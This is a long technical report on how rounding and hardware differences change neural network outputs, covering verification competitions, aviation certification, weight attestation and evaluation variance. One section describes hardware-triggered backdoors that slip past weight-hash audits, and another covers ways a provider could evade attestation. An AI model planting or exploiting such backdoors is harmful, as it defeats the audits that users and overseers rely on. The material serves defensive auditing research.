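Most of these proofs were probably wrong. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for violations, and its developer calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". Every instance in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, according to its designers, so all 30 accepted proofs were mistakes. The CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately included instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, so at most about 164 of NNV's 190 proofs could be correct. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and it may have used that method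 here. With no tolerance, NNV won this benchmark with 1,900 points. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it kept 171 proofs but received 19 penalties and finished last with −1,140 points. That change alone accounts for its drop from fifth to sixth place overall.

The two MetaRoom cases are less clear. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic. The benchmark considers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the pixels may vary so little that even the 10⁻⁶ tolerance noticeably widens their range. PyRAT's two proofs may have been correct, in which case the organisers penalised them because of the tolerance.

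### The 2026 rules

A competition can accept a counterexample even when another tool has correctly proved the network robust. Suppose that arithmetic is exact, that one pixel x may vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the margin of the correct class is 0.6000005 − x. The margin is smallest at x = 0.6, where it is 0.0000005, so the network is robust and tool A proves it. Tool B submits x = 0.600001, which is outside the permitted range by 10⁻⁶. The margin there is −0.0000005, so the label is wrong. If the organisers allow an error of 10⁻⁶ in the input, they have to accept B's counterexample even though A's proof is correct, because the tolerance in effect widens the permitted range.

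*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for removing the tolerance on inputs, which now have to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on each input in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, with fixed versions of the supporting software, and allow a tolerance only on the output.

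| Input in the permitted range? | Output in the reference run | Points for the counterexample | Overrules another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Breaks the property | 10 | Yes |
| Yes | Within 10⁻⁴ of breaking it | 10 | No |
| Yes | Further away | −150 | No |
| No | Any | −150 | No |

Under these rules, B would lose 150 points for submitting 0.600001. But B could submit 0.6 instead, where the margin is well within 10⁻⁴ of zero but still positive, so the label is correct. B would get 10 points and A would keep its 10, so both answers can still earn points, but B can no longer make A lose 150 points with a near miss.

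The organisers kept the output tolerance because a real counterexample close to the decision boundary may narrowly fail in the reference run, for instance if ONNX Runtime adds numbers in a different order from the tool. The tolerance is absolute, which is one weakness. If a designer divides the weights and biases of the last layer by 1,000, every label stays the same, but a margin of 0.05 shrinks to 0.00005 and falls within the tolerance.

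Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself a rounded computation and may differ from the exact network that many verifiers analyse. Using the same software each time makes the organisers' decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues write that it "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases. The processor can also vary, because the organisers use the CPU of whichever machine the tool's team chose.

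At least one contradiction remained in the 2026 results. A benchmark on adaptive cruise control had 50 instances, of which α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16. Two other tools, Vibecheck and PyRAT, each refuted 17, so each must have refuted at least one instance that α,β-CROWN proved. All three got full points without penalties. The rules treat near misses this way, but the totals don't show how close the outputs were.

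Rounding probably caused few of the 1,135 incorrect answers in the main track that year. A new tool, Agate, gave 955 of them, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP are harder to explain. It had none on that benchmark in the 2025 results with no tolerance, and its team lists the same version of the code for both years. The exact check on inputs may be responsible, but the organisers also introduced a new specification format. Without those penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

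### What aviation authorities ask for

Some of the competition's networks come from aviation. One benchmark uses 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Another, from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, uses networks that estimate how long a mechanical component will last. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 Collins instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. But the proofs apply to ONNX files, and the organisers checked the counterexamples on rented servers. An aircraft would run the model on different hardware, after engineers had converted it, perhaps by rewriting it in C or storing its weights with fewer bits.

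Two documents deal with this step. One is a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. The other is a standard that two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing together. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues, says that at a high level both require the applicant to confirm that the model achieves its intended function and maintains its training performance in the target environment.

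Maintaining performance is a weaker condition than returning identical outputs. Suppose a model gets 9,800 of 10,000 test cases right. If the conversion corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right ones wrong, the score is still 9,800, even though the converted model answers 20 cases differently. An applicant relying on a verifier's proof would therefore need a separate argument that the conversion preserved the proved property.

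In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists the kinds of evidence it expects, including robustness testing, monitoring of performance in service, and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which versions are in use. Configuration control matters here because an update can change the rounding. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk. An earlier report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, treats the change of environment as a separate topic, with a chapter on the environments for learning and inference (running the trained model).

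Applicants get less help with how to produce the evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting other objectives in EASA's framework, such as defining the conditions in which a model may operate. If there are none for conversion either, an applicant would have to propose and justify a numerical tolerance.

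### Where the two aviation documents stand

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024. It covers only Level 1 and Level 2 applications, in which AI assists people or works with them under their oversight. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds more highly automated systems and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, and in September the agency still called it a proposed issue. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

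The joint standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE and SAE formed their committee in 2019, and an older EUROCAE page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2025. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 under the title *Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI*, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from the same month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) already give June 2026 as the target. In June 2026 EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The title has also become more modest, with "considerations" for development and assurance replacing a process standard for certification approval.

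### A reference environment or the deployed one

The competition and the aviation authorities need different things from a check. VNN-COMP's organisers have to judge every tool the same way and aren't responsible for deploying the networks, so a fixed reference environment suits them. However, a result from that environment on a borderline input may not hold on other machines. An aircraft maker needs to know what the model will do on the aircraft, so evidence from the target hardware is more relevant, although someone has to produce it for each product.

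An aircraft maker can fix the whole deployment environment more easily than a company that runs a model on shared servers, so repeated runs should normally match. EUROCAE's page probably overstates the nondeterminism of networks whose weights no longer change when it describes AI systems, unlike other avionics software, as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The greater numerical risk is that the model on board differs consistently from the one engineers trained and verified.

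Neither tests on the target hardware nor a typical verifier's proof can establish practical soundness. Murray's certifier could establish it for small networks if the hardware rounds as the certifier assumes. For larger networks, an applicant could at least use the aircraft's own hardware to run the inputs for which a verifier finds the smallest margins. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that hold across hardware platforms. These would be more useful to an aircraft maker than near misses on a server, because a larger violation is more likely to remain after the conversion.

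## What a matching weight hash does and does not establish

An aircraft maker can run a model on the aircraft's own hardware before anyone relies on it, but customers of an online model usually can't see the machine it runs on. A provider can offer them weight attestation, which links the weights in use to the ones an auditor examined. Done well, attestation leaves little doubt about the weights, but the auditor's results may still not hold exactly in the customers' deployment environment.

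### From a hash to a signed report

Weight attestation starts with a hash of the weight file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the server's file and the auditor's have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical.

A hash alone doesn't show who approved a file, but a signature can. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signer hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Besides the weights, the list can include the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. NVIDIA signs its published models this way. Anyone with the matching public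 key can check the signature. The checking program then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed ones, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. A match proves that the holder of the private key approved exactly these files.

Neither check shows which file the server loaded. A provider could keep the audited file on disk and answer customers with a cheaper model. The provider can rule this out by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines as a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system. The machine's owner can't read or alter the computation, and the hardware can produce a signed report of the software it launched.

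*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the attestation report is produced. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software in turn and combines the hash with the contents of a protected register, so changing any piece would change the final value. The chip signs this value, called a measurement, with a key that the manufacturer has certified, so a remote user can check that the report comes from a genuine chip.

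A GPU can produce its own signed report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the user checks the reports from both the main processor and the GPU, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the loss of speed at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

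Even these reports may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that the program in the TEE be a general-purpose loader, which reads whatever weights the model's owner supplies. The same loader, with the same measurement, may serve many models, so to identify the model it also has to hash the weights it receives and include that hash in a signed report.

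In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that checks whether the model a provider serves is the one that was audited. The developer sends the encrypted weights to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor sends the test questions and the program that runs the test. The TEE hashes all three, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. When the provider later serves the model, a TEE hashes the weights again and stops if the hash doesn't match the audited one. Customers encrypt their prompts with a key tied to that TEE's report, so the provider can't show them one machine's report and answer from another. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

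| Step | What a successful check proves | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the hash of a file | The file is the one the auditor examined | The server may have loaded another file |
| Check the signature | The key's holder approved this list of files | The signer may not have tested the model |
| Check the TEE's report of its software | A genuine chip launched a known program | The program may have loaded other weights |
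| Check the hash of the weights in a signed report | The program loaded the audited weights | The outputs may differ from those in the audit |

The last two rows depend on assumptions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design requires that nobody has stolen the hardware's secret key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists faulty code inside the TEE and physical attacks among the dangers its protection doesn't cover. Somebody also has to establish what the measured program does. If its developers have made the build reproducible, outsiders can compile the published source code and check whether they get the same measurement. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem.

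### One weight file, many functions

Even if every check succeeds, the auditor's and customer's copies of the model may not compute the same function. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) describe a trained model as a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. Different software and batch sizes add more functions to the family.

One of their examples is a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. Its squared norm, the sum of the squared entries, should be 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. They got 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100, because the software chose a different kernel for each GPU. Just below 1, float32 numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the A100's result is one step below 1 and the H100's is 16 steps below. The A100's result is as accurate as float32 allows, because float32 stores 0.01 as a slightly smaller number, and 0.99999994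 is the closest float32 value to the exact sum for those stored entries.

The two functions can differ even on the same type of chip. An A100 can be divided into several virtual GPUs. Möller and colleagues compared a full A100 with a virtual one and found that ResNet-18, an image classifier, gave bit-identical outputs on both, but two other classifiers, a Vision Transformer and EfficientNetV2-S, could give different outputs. A virtual GPU normally has only some of the card's cores, which probably leads the library to choose different kernels for some operations. An attestation that records only "A100" may therefore be too vague, although Cankaya found identical values on two whole A100 cards from different companies.

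In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. They ran the model on three systems without random sampling, and its answer depended on the system.

| Serving program | Attention software | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
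|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% |

A few rounding steps in the logits could account for the whole change from 38% to 56%. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so "No" was ahead by 0.5 on the first system, level on the second and behind by 0.25 on the third. The model ran in bfloat16, and all three gaps are multiples of 0.125, the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32.

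### Why platforms disagree

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran image classifiers in one version of TensorFlow on 75 platforms, 11 of them with GPUs, and traced the differences in their outputs to their causes. For the same weights and image, the platforms produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities.

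The 64 platforms without a GPU produced between 3 and 16 different results, depending on the model, but each platform always repeated its own result exactly. The results differed between platforms mainly because of instructions that process several numbers at once. A processor that handles 512 bits at a time can work on 16 float32 numbers together, while one that handles 256 bits can only work on 8, so they group the terms of a sum differently.

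The number of cores also mattered. With two cores each, nine Intel and AMD processor types gave five different results, but with 16 or more cores they gave only three. As more cores share the work, each core's part becomes too small for the widest instructions, so different processors group the numbers the same way. A provider could therefore change a model's outputs just by renting a larger server with the same type of processor.

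On GPUs, outputs varied between runs mainly because TensorFlow did not always choose the same convolution method. Before the first run, it timed each available method once on random data and picked the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change which one it picked. In 33 runs of the same model on a P100, an older NVIDIA GPU, Schlögl and colleagues saw six different sequences of methods and four different results. Across all the GPU tests, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. The language-model software that Cankaya studied selects kernels by a fixed rule instead.

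TensorFlow has a setting that makes it choose the first available method instead of the fastest. This doesn't make different GPUs produce the same results, because they may not offer the same methods. Changing the number format didn't remove all the differences either. On one group of processors, the same model gave nine different results in float32, four in float64 and three in float16.

### Identifying the hardware from the outputs

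The differences depend on the hardware and software, so a customer can try to use them as evidence of what a provider is running. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) considered a buyer who pays for a model on H100s and suspects that the provider uses cheaper GPUs. They asked language models to produce random words, collected the logits, and trained a classifier to recognise each system from patterns in the logits' bits.

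A test with Llama-3.1-8B covered 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the attention software. Using 256 requests, the classifier identified the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It was always right about systems running in bfloat16, but only 64 to 74% right about those in float16. In a more realistic test with SGLang on rented GPUs, it was 99.1% accurate over 16 combinations.

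This works much less well if the tester can't run the same model on every candidate system. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, it identified the number format with 22.7% to 60.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Some systems also produced the same outputs, including two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation (the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti) and different CUDA versions on identical hardware, so no such test could distinguish them. Batch size affects the logits too, so each common batch size needs its own analysis.

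Many providers return text without logits, but Wimbauer and colleagues showed that text can be enough to identify the serving program, attention software and GPU. They tested 30 combinations of these components, using prompts with near-ties, such as difficult yes-or-no questions. With random sampling turned off, they identified all three components every time, and 113 prompts were enough. With moderate sampling (a temperature of 0.6), average accuracy for the GPU type fell to 59%, compared with 33% for guessing.

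A customer could use such a test to check the hardware when the provider offers only a weight hash. The result is weaker evidence than a signed report from the GPU. The tester needs reference systems for comparison, and these are hard to set up when the provider uses its own private software. A provider could also hide the traces by adding a little noise, though this would make its answers somewhat less consistent.

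### Deliberate differences and the hash

Möller and colleagues showed that someone who prepares an image classifier can exploit numerical differences so that a model inspected on one GPU classifies chosen inputs differently on another. A hash check can't detect this, because both GPUs load the same weight file.

They then tested several defences. The percentages below are the shares of manipulated cases that still worked.

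| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of fine-tuning | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Running a float32 model partly in lower precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, here on a small amount of clean data. Changing the batch size stopped nearly every case on some combinations of model and hardware, but almost none on others. Random noise in the input helped only when it was fairly large. Möller and colleagues therefore recommend changing the model itself rather than relying on ordinary variation in deployment to disrupt the manipulation.

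Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a hash taken beforehand no longer matches. The audit results also come from the old weights. The random weight changes that Zombori and colleagues proposed as a defence for verifiers cause the same problem. The simplest solution is to fine-tune first, then audit, hash and sign the new version. If the buyer fine-tunes after the audit, the deployed model will not match any file an auditor has examined.

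A TEE could carry out the fine-tuning and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. Schnabl and colleagues already do this for quantised copies and say the method could cover fine-tuning. The statement would prove where the new weights came from, but not that they pass the same tests as the old ones.

### How often natural differences matter

Schlögl and colleagues found that labels rarely changed for natural images in models that nobody had tampered with, so test scores usually don't reveal the numerical differences between processors. In one of their examples, two Intel processors label a picture "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gives the same label with 0.98742346. For another picture, the confidence is almost exactly one half, and the AMD processor labels it "Coat" while the others choose "Shirt". *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance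 under Distributed Deployment* (2026) also distinguishes between large and small margins in models that interpret medical images.

For an ordinary image classifier from a trusted source, a matching hash is good evidence that the deployed model will behave much as it did in the audit. The hash detects wrong weights, which are a bigger risk to the customer than a different summation order.

This reassurance is weaker for language models, because rounding can alter any of the many tokens in a long answer. If a change of GPU gave each token an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being altered, a 5,000-token answer would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one altered token. Many such changes would only replace a word with a synonym, but some could affect a calculation or a yes-or-no answer.

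### What to record and test besides the hash

If customers are to rely on an attestation for the model's behaviour, it must also describe the deployment environment. A TEE can provide much of this evidence. The GPU's report can identify the hardware, and the measurement of the TEE's software covers the library versions if the machine measures the libraries at launch. The program can add its number format and attention software to a signed report. Batch size is harder to report because it changes from moment to moment, but Cankaya points out that recording it takes only one integer per forward pass.

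Some services already record more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the software that runs it. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the OpenSSF standard, it identified only the files and their signer, but they planned to add details such as the hardware used.

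An attestation should also state which version of the model produced the audit score. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a Llama model with 4-bit weights on an ordinary processor and scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A 16-bit version on a GPU scored 58.9%. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since they used only 500 questions and the 4-bit model's score varied from 48.6% to 52.6% across three set-ups. Still, Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could rely on an audit of the smaller version when deploying the full model. The signed statement would correctly show that the smaller version came from the full model, but a customer might wrongly assume that the two behave alike.

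Schlögl and colleagues advise researchers to publish precise intermediate results and details of their hardware so that others can compare their own. An auditor could similarly sign the logits for a few hundred fixed inputs. If the deployed system returned different bits under the recorded settings, the auditor would know that something in the environment had changed, even though the weight hash still matched.

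Running the audit's tests on the deployment hardware gives more direct evidence, including about errors unrelated to rounding. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reported problems in which vLLM and SGLang produced poor or inconsistent output without obviously failing. About 19% came from numerical precision alone. The others included errors in the serving software, its implementation of a model and its kernels. In 43.8% of the reports, the text looked normal but the model scored worse on standard tests. If the files were unchanged, a weight hash would match in all of these cases, but a test on the deployed system could reveal the lower score.

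The tests should use the batch sizes that customers will encounter, including those at busy times, and the provider should repeat them after a software update or a move to other GPUs. These tests protect less against a dishonest supplier, because an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the inputs that the supplier chose. If a model comes from an unknown source, the buyer would do better to fine-tune it first and then test the fine-tuned version on the hardware that will serve it.

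## Evaluation scores that change with batch size and hardware

Repeating a test may give a different score, even on the deployed system. Language models usually pick each token at random, with more likely tokens coming up more often, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour the most likely ones. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the largest logit. Answers can still differ between runs at this setting, although evaluators often run a test once and expect anyone who repeats it to get the same answers.

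### From server load to a different answer

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), compared two answers that one model gave to the same question. The answers were identical until the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, both had about 46.65%, with "have" very slightly ahead. The gap between the two logits was therefore 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second.

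A gap of 0.125 is a single step in bfloat16 for numbers between 16 and 32, so one change in rounding can close it. Suppose a server is handling ten requests, and the sums for "know" and "have" come to 20.10 and 20.06. They round to 20.125 and 20, so "know" wins. Then an eleventh request arrives, and the library switches to a kernel that splits the sums in different places. The sum for "have" now comes to 20.07, which also rounds to 20.125, and the two tokens are tied. SGLang breaks ties by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, according to Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-42*. If "have" comes first, it wins, even though its sum before rounding was lower both times.

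Rounding error can change one word of an answer, and the rest of the text then builds on that word. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

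Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server that received six requests per second. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs had almost nothing in common word for word.

In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed a prompt once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens. But while the model was generating an answer, two batch sizes gave matching results less often as the text got longer.

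### How often a near-tie flips

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in token probabilities rather than in the output text. It ran ten MMLU questions 50 times each per setting, batched with other randomly chosen questions. The tests covered four models, batch sizes from 2 to 16, and four types of chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

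This follows from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and the first has a logit higher by d, its probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Increasing d by 0.125 raises a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%.

The variation was about the same across all the models and chips, and across versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models change their answers more than others because their predictions are more often uncertain or their answers are longer, not because their arithmetic is noisier. Each test used bfloat16 on a single chip.

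How often a token flips also depends on how common near-ties are. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in texts from three models. The gap was usually large, with medians from 4 to 19, but about 1% of positions were within 0.1 of a tie. For small x, the share of positions within x of a tie was roughly 0.1x. Switching GPU types shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16.

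A shift flips the token only if it is larger than the gap and in the right direction, and half of shifts are in the right direction. The chance per token is roughly ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 1 in 300, so a 500-token answer has a nearly 80% chance of changing somewhere. This rough estimate agrees fairly well with the measurements. Between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, got different text on at least one pair of GPU types. The median gap at the first changed token was 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step, the same as the gap between "know" and "have".

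### One test in twelve configurations

A changed text may still contain the right answer, so Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. They ran each test at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which covered every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

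The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations for two of the tests, AIME'24 (30 problems from a mathematics competition) and MATH500 (500 problems).

| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, bfloat16 (points) | AIME'24 accuracy, float32 (points) | MATH500 accuracy, bfloat16 (points) | MATH500 accuracy, float32 (points) | AIME'24 answer length, bfloat16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 |
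| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 |

(The paper gives three of these zeros as numbers around 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁷, which are presumably rounding errors in the standard deviation itself.)

The largest figure, which Yuan and colleagues summarise as "up to 9% variation", is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 scores on 30 problems. It is easy to misread as the difference between the best and worst scores, which must be at least 20 points. The answer lengths vary so much partly because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the other two models up to 2,048.

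Yuan and colleagues also compared how much the probability of the top token varied under different settings. It varied more with four GPUs than with two, slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more with small batches than with large ones. Fu and colleagues found the opposite for batch size, but the two results may be compatible because they kept the hardware fixed and changed the other questions in the batch. A larger batch can shrink through more sizes as shorter answers finish, which would give it more possible summation orders.

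### Numerical variation and sampling error

Any test with few questions gives an uncertain score, even if the arithmetic is exact. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For 30 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%.

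The standard error includes variation from the choice of questions, but the largest figure in the table, also about 9 points, does not, because Yuan and colleagues used the same questions each time. Suppose a model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Repeating the test with the same 30 questions then gives a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points. The choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and the two combine to give the original 9 (5.5² + 7.3² ≈ 9.1²). The measured 9.15 is well above 5.5, but a standard deviation calculated from only 12 scores is itself uncertain by about a fifth.

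Averaging 16 runs would reduce the first part from 5.5 to 1.4 points but leave the second unchanged, so the total would fall only from 9.1 to 7.4. Using more questions would reduce both parts.

Yuan and colleagues also averaged repeated runs, taking the mean of 16 runs at a temperature of 0.7 in each of six configurations. The means for AIME'24 had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 points in bfloat16 and 0 to 1.2 in float32. The paper describes limited precision as a source of variance beyond the intended randomness. But random token choice alone would produce standard deviations about this large, as the 1.4 points in the example show.

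Rounding seems more likely to act like a new random seed, changing the model's outputs without making them better or worse on average. In float32, one model had exactly the same mean in all six configurations, probably because the differences were too small to change any of the random choices. If rounding does act like a new seed, an interval calculated from the spread of many runs with different seeds already includes most of the numerical noise, while a single run at temperature zero with no interval doesn't account for it.

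Run-to-run noise matters more when two models answer the same questions, because the effect of question difficulty then largely cancels out. If each model's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 7.8 points. A five-point lead after one run each would therefore be very little evidence that one model is better.

### When numerical noise matters to a safety evaluation

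On a test with hundreds of questions, rounding is unlikely to change the conclusion unless the conclusion depends on a point or two, as it can when there is a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 30 dangerous tasks. One changed result moves the score by 3.3 points, which could move the model across the threshold. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 5.5 points, a developer who tried 12 configurations and published only the lowest score could expect it to be about 9 points below the average. Fixing the settings in advance and publishing every run would prevent this selective reporting.

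A single run at temperature zero is also a poor way to look for rare failures. Eight of the 1,000 answers about Feynman took the less common branch. If that branch had led to dangerous instructions, a tester who sent one request would have had a 99.2% chance of missing it, and would have needed about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. Batch-invariant kernels would not help, because every run of the test would follow the same branch, while customers who use a higher temperature could still get the other one. A better test is to sample many answers at the temperature customers use and count the failures. If none of n independent answers fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

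Agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results, are more exposed to rounding error than models that answer single questions. If 1 token in 300 flips, a run of 100,000 tokens is practically certain to change, and one different command can alter files that all the later steps depend on. Yuan and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues did not test agents, so it is unclear how much rounding changes agents' success rates. Long runs are expensive, so evaluators may afford only a few for each task.

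Yuan and colleagues recommend running an evaluation several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend using float32. Repeated runs on a test system can't reveal a consistent difference between that system and the deployment environment, so they don't replace tests in the deployment environment.

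Repeated runs also can't recreate a particular text. An evaluator who wants to know why an agent deleted a file may need the same run again, and an engineer comparing two versions of a program needs to know that any difference in output comes from the program. Both need kernels or serving software that remove the variation.

### Batch-invariant kernels

According to Thinking Machines, making a language model batch-invariant requires changing three operations: matrix multiplication, attention, and a normalisation step that rescales each token's internal values. All three add up long lists of numbers. For the normalisation step, one core can handle each row from start to finish, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used the same kernel configuration for every matrix size.

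Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens in the text, and a server with few requests has to split those sums into parts to keep the GPU busy. Ordinary software chooses the number of parts to suit the load, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 at one time and two parts of 500 at another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always form three parts of 256 and one of 232.

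A similar problem arises when the server has already stored its work on the start of a text. If it has stored 80 tokens and then receives 48 more, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, but only four for all 128 together, so the summation order differs. Thinking Machines avoided this by adding the new tokens to the same store before the attention kernel starts.

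These restrictions reduce speed. Thinking Machines' matrix kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Serving 1,000 short requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel, though the company had made little effort to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that SGLang's developers built on this work. Gond and colleagues found that this mode processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode on an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

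The slowdown can be greater when only one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, because SGLang has to run the whole batch through the slower kernels. With 11 ordinary requests, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the rate fell to 415.

Newer kernels seem to avoid most of this loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into the software for its own model. DeepSeek gave up split-K, which cannot guarantee batch invariance. It uses two kernels to generate tokens, and both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the result. The paper describes the overhead of this method as negligible. A company that designs both the model and its kernels probably has an easier task than developers whose program must serve many models.

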